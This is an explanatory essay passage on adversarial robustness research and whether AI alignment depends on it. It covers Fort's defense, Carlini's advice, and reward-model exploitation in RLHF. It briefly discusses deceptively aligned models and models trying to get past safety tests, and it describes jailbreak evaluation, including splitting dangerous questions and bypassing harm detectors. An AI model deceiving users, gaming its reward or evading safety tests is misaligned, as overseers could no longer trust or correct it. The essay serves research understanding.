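With stronger adversarial training, the three models became more robust under the adaptive attack but scored lower on AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would have ranked them in the wrong order. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's adversarially trained models may well keep more accuracy than the released models, which kept 11% and 14%, but their AutoAttack scores can't show how much more.

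## How the comparison with alignment has held up

None of the eight LessWrong comments on Fort's essay discusses whether alignment resembles the vision problem, and none mentions the later attack on the defense. Most are about the paper. One reader noticed that its method of generating images with CLIP was nearly identical to one popular in 2021. Another asked whether the model was available, and a third quoted passages about the multi-resolution input and the self-ensemble.

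The only disagreement was about human vision. A reader recalled two portraits that looked almost the same, one clearly of a man and the other of a woman, but couldn't find them again. Someone then linked to a pair of this kind, and one reader listed differences in the hairline, eyes and jaw in about 45 seconds.

In March 2026, Fort's essay had 42 points and 2 comments on the Alignment Forum's page *Adversarial Examples (AI)*. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean's 2023 essay for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, had 35 points and 27 comments. Much of the argument over whether alignment depends on adversarial robustness therefore took place more than a year before Fort wrote.

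### Carlini's advice

Fort closed his essay with a warning from Nicholas Carlini, who later helped to break the defense. In Fort's version, Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". The transcript of Carlini's 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, has the milder phrase "very limited progress". But Carlini also warned his audience of alignment researchers that they could have "nothing to show for it" in ten years if they repeated his field's mistakes, so Fort didn't misrepresent the talk's tone.

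Fort wants researchers to solve the vision problem first because alignment is harder, but Carlini advised them to choose alignment problems that don't contain it. He said that anyone who takes on "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem" is going to lose. He thought there were many ways to avoid doing so but didn't describe any.

Fort and Carlini agree that if alignment includes adversarial examples, nobody can solve it without dealing with them. Fort assumes it does, while Carlini thinks researchers have some choice about whether to include them.

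Carlini gave several reasons why alignment is the harder problem. An attack on an image classifier only has to produce a wrong label, which is easy to check. A rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" has no mathematical formula that gives 1 when a model breaks it and 0 otherwise. Even with such a formula, an automatic search would need a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to a violation. Text is also harder to search because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts.

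An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend, and Carlini agreed that it might. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt may have a thousand words from a limited vocabulary. He was more concerned about testing. He said he could judge a new image defense in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

The two days look optimistic in the case of Fort's defense, where a team that included Carlini published figures and later had to correct them. Still, Fort could prove the error because both sides accepted the 8/255 bound and could measure it. People who disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful have nothing comparable to measure.

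Carlini also explained why alignment researchers should study adversaries even if they don't expect an attack. An adversary gives an estimate of the worst case. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its user fails, the model is unlikely to deceive its user by chance. The estimate is reliable only if the adversary searches well. AutoAttack failed to fool Fort's model on many images, but that revealed little about the worst case, because the model's gradients had misled the search.

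### Whether alignment depends on robustness

Gleave and McLean had argued in 2023 that much of alignment does depend on robustness, because most proposals use one AI system to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a chatbot's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from the reward model. If some bad answers get high scores by mistake, training will push the chatbot toward them. The reward model therefore corresponds to the image classifier, and the training process to the attacker.

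They rated the risk as high for this method and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. They considered it lower for models that learn by imitating people, which have little incentive to exploit anything, and for tools that only test a finished model. They also doubted that greater ability alone would solve the problem. In an experiment they cited, a specially trained opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo.

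Their ratings were subjective, as were their estimates of whether and when researchers would solve robustness. They gave a 20% chance to it being solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), 45% to it being solved afterward and 35% to it never being solved. They would consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard is lower than perfect accuracy because it allows mistakes with limited consequences.

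In the LessWrong discussion of their essay, one reader replied that poor robustness mainly makes training less efficient. The reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible answer, only about the kinds of answers the chatbot currently gives. When the chatbot's answers begin to exploit a flaw in the reward model, people reviewing them see the bad ones. Their corrections improve the reward model, and training continues. A less robust reward model needs more corrections, but the reader believed that larger models were learning from fewer. The reader also expected such failures to appear early and do little harm.

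A participant defending the essay answered that the amount of work could be enormous if people had to correct most of the flaws one by one. People might also fail to keep up once models were learning to do things that humans can't. And a mistake in the rewards might strengthen a harmful tendency, which further training could then make harder to detect. But the defender agreed that regular human corrections make the method fail more gradually. Neither side had measurements of how many corrections future systems would need, so the exchange didn't settle the main question.

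Even Gleave and McLean preferred alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable AI systems over trying to solve robustness. They noted that robustness had already received a great deal of attention, with modest results. Their preference is close to Carlini's advice, and it counts against Fort's claim that the vision problem "simply has to be solved" along the way. Alignment may need more robustness than today's systems have, but some approaches need much less of it than others.

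### Attackers and models with aims of their own

The analogy is weaker for deceptive alignment, which Fort mentioned only briefly. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for an image that fools a classifier, which has no aims of its own, whereas a deceptively aligned model does the misleading itself. Making such a model harder to fool wouldn't change its aims. Gleave and McLean also point out that an aligned system isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it. A system could therefore be robust or aligned without being both.

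The attacker in vision is more like a model trying to get past a safety test. Gleave and McLean thought a model might have a reason to do this if it had long-term goals and understood its own situation. But they thought it would be difficult, because the model might know little about the test and couldn't practice on it. A white-box attacker on the vision benchmark can see the whole classifier and make unlimited attempts, which are advantages such a model might not have.

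In other ways, the benchmark makes the defender's task easier. In a LessWrong discussion from before Fort's essay, a reader pointed out that adversarial training requires a rule about which attacks to allow and a correct label for every attacked example. For images, researchers use the 8/255 bound and assume that the original label still applies. But a powerful AI searching for plans people would approve of has no such bound, and its plans could lead to situations unlike any people have judged before. Asking people about each one would be slow, and their judgment might fail in very strange cases.

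### What people see at 8/255

Fort's claim about human vision is easier to test. In his essay he denied that any small change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two images, altered within the 8/255 bound, that had fooled his defense. The model had mistaken a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of classes, and Fort reports that most people made the same mistakes as the model.

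He argues that benchmarks should not count such cases as simple failures, because the change has altered what people see. This is reasonable, but it also weakens his general claim that human vision is safe from small changes. A house and a road are easier to confuse than a cat and a rocket, though, especially in a picture only 32 pixels wide.

Two images are also very little evidence. Fort selected them, and the short list may have influenced the answers. He doesn't report how the audience classified the original pictures, which may already have been ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues looked at images from their corrected attack and found that some of the changes made visual sense, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. They didn't count how many there were of each.

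Bartoldson and colleagues did count, though for a different model. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's record network. The three people also classified the originals, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

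By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, or about 7% of the 10,000-image test set. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, much as Fort's audience did. The others showed no clear object. These results support Fort's complaint about the benchmark and show that small changes can sometimes mislead people who have plenty of time to look. But the remaining 1,902 images were valid, so most of the network's errors were real. Its accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49% when the team left out the invalid images.

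Excluding invalid images in the same way would do little for Fort's defense. The released model kept 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the corrected attack. If 7% of the attacked images were also invalid, excluding them would raise that to about 12%. Attacks on Fort's model may change what people see more often than attacks on Bartoldson's do, but the defense would look strong only if they did so in most cases.

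In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that resist small changes to images also classify images as people do. They took four of the more robust classifiers trained on ImageNet and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. One might answer "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

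On pictures designed to make two classifiers give opposite answers, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average across classifiers has to be about 50%, because a person who chooses one of the two answers agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. The narrow range does show that no classifier was clearly closer to people than the rest. People mostly agreed with each other on these pictures, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

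A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to create the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusual, because the search had selected them for causing disagreement. They also weren't slightly altered photographs, so the experiment didn't measure robustness to changes of a bounded size.

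The results matter for Fort's analogy because he wants machines to learn the same vision function that people have, and he treats adversarial examples as the clearest sign that they haven't. Models that succeed on the benchmark might still not have learned that function. But the four main models were only partly robust, with AutoAttack accuracies of 42% to 62% at a bound of 4/255, so a fully robust model might agree with people more often.

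### Vision and language models in 2026

In April 2026, the newest models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 were from 2024. The table gives the best score among each year's models, with each model scored under the strongest attack known for it.

| Year of model | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 66.56 |
| 2022 | 65.79 |
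| 2023 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 73.71 |

The best score rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. Carlini had shown a similar curve in his talk. The early trend had made him fairly optimistic, since it seemed on course to reach about 90% by 2024.

The slightly higher records that Bunzel lists are AutoAttack scores of models with an added component called MeanSparse. Stronger attacks reduce these scores to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and 42.25% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the scores of the same models without MeanSparse. The records that stood when Fort wrote his essay are therefore still the best on either RobustBench leaderboard. This may partly reflect a loss of interest, because the leaderboards include only submitted models and much of the field has moved on to language models.

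Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Position* that this move has made progress even harder. All but Rando had also attacked Fort's defense. The four point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that attacks on language models have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded, but the judge can be wrong. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

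Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached a similar view in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They describe a test from vision that doesn't carry over well to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace the whole picture. If the attack fails, the attack or the evaluation is flawed. In early 2025, automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, while skilled people succeeded. A failed automated attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe.

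Both groups recommend working on smaller problems with clear measures of success, which is close to Fort's reason for working on vision. Rando and colleagues say that researchers have little hope with the broad problems of language models if they can't make progress on narrow, formal ones. But language models can provide narrow problems too. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one kind of harm at a time in models that anyone can download and study.

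Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons for more optimism. Some researchers think that language models could be easier to protect, because a model can refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context, whereas an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. But people can split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. Other researchers note that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case.

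They also describe a defense that has failed in a similar way in both fields. Researchers once tried to detect adversarial images from signs inside the network, and later attacks got past those detectors. More recent defenses look for signs of harmful behavior inside language models, and other researchers have already bypassed some of them.
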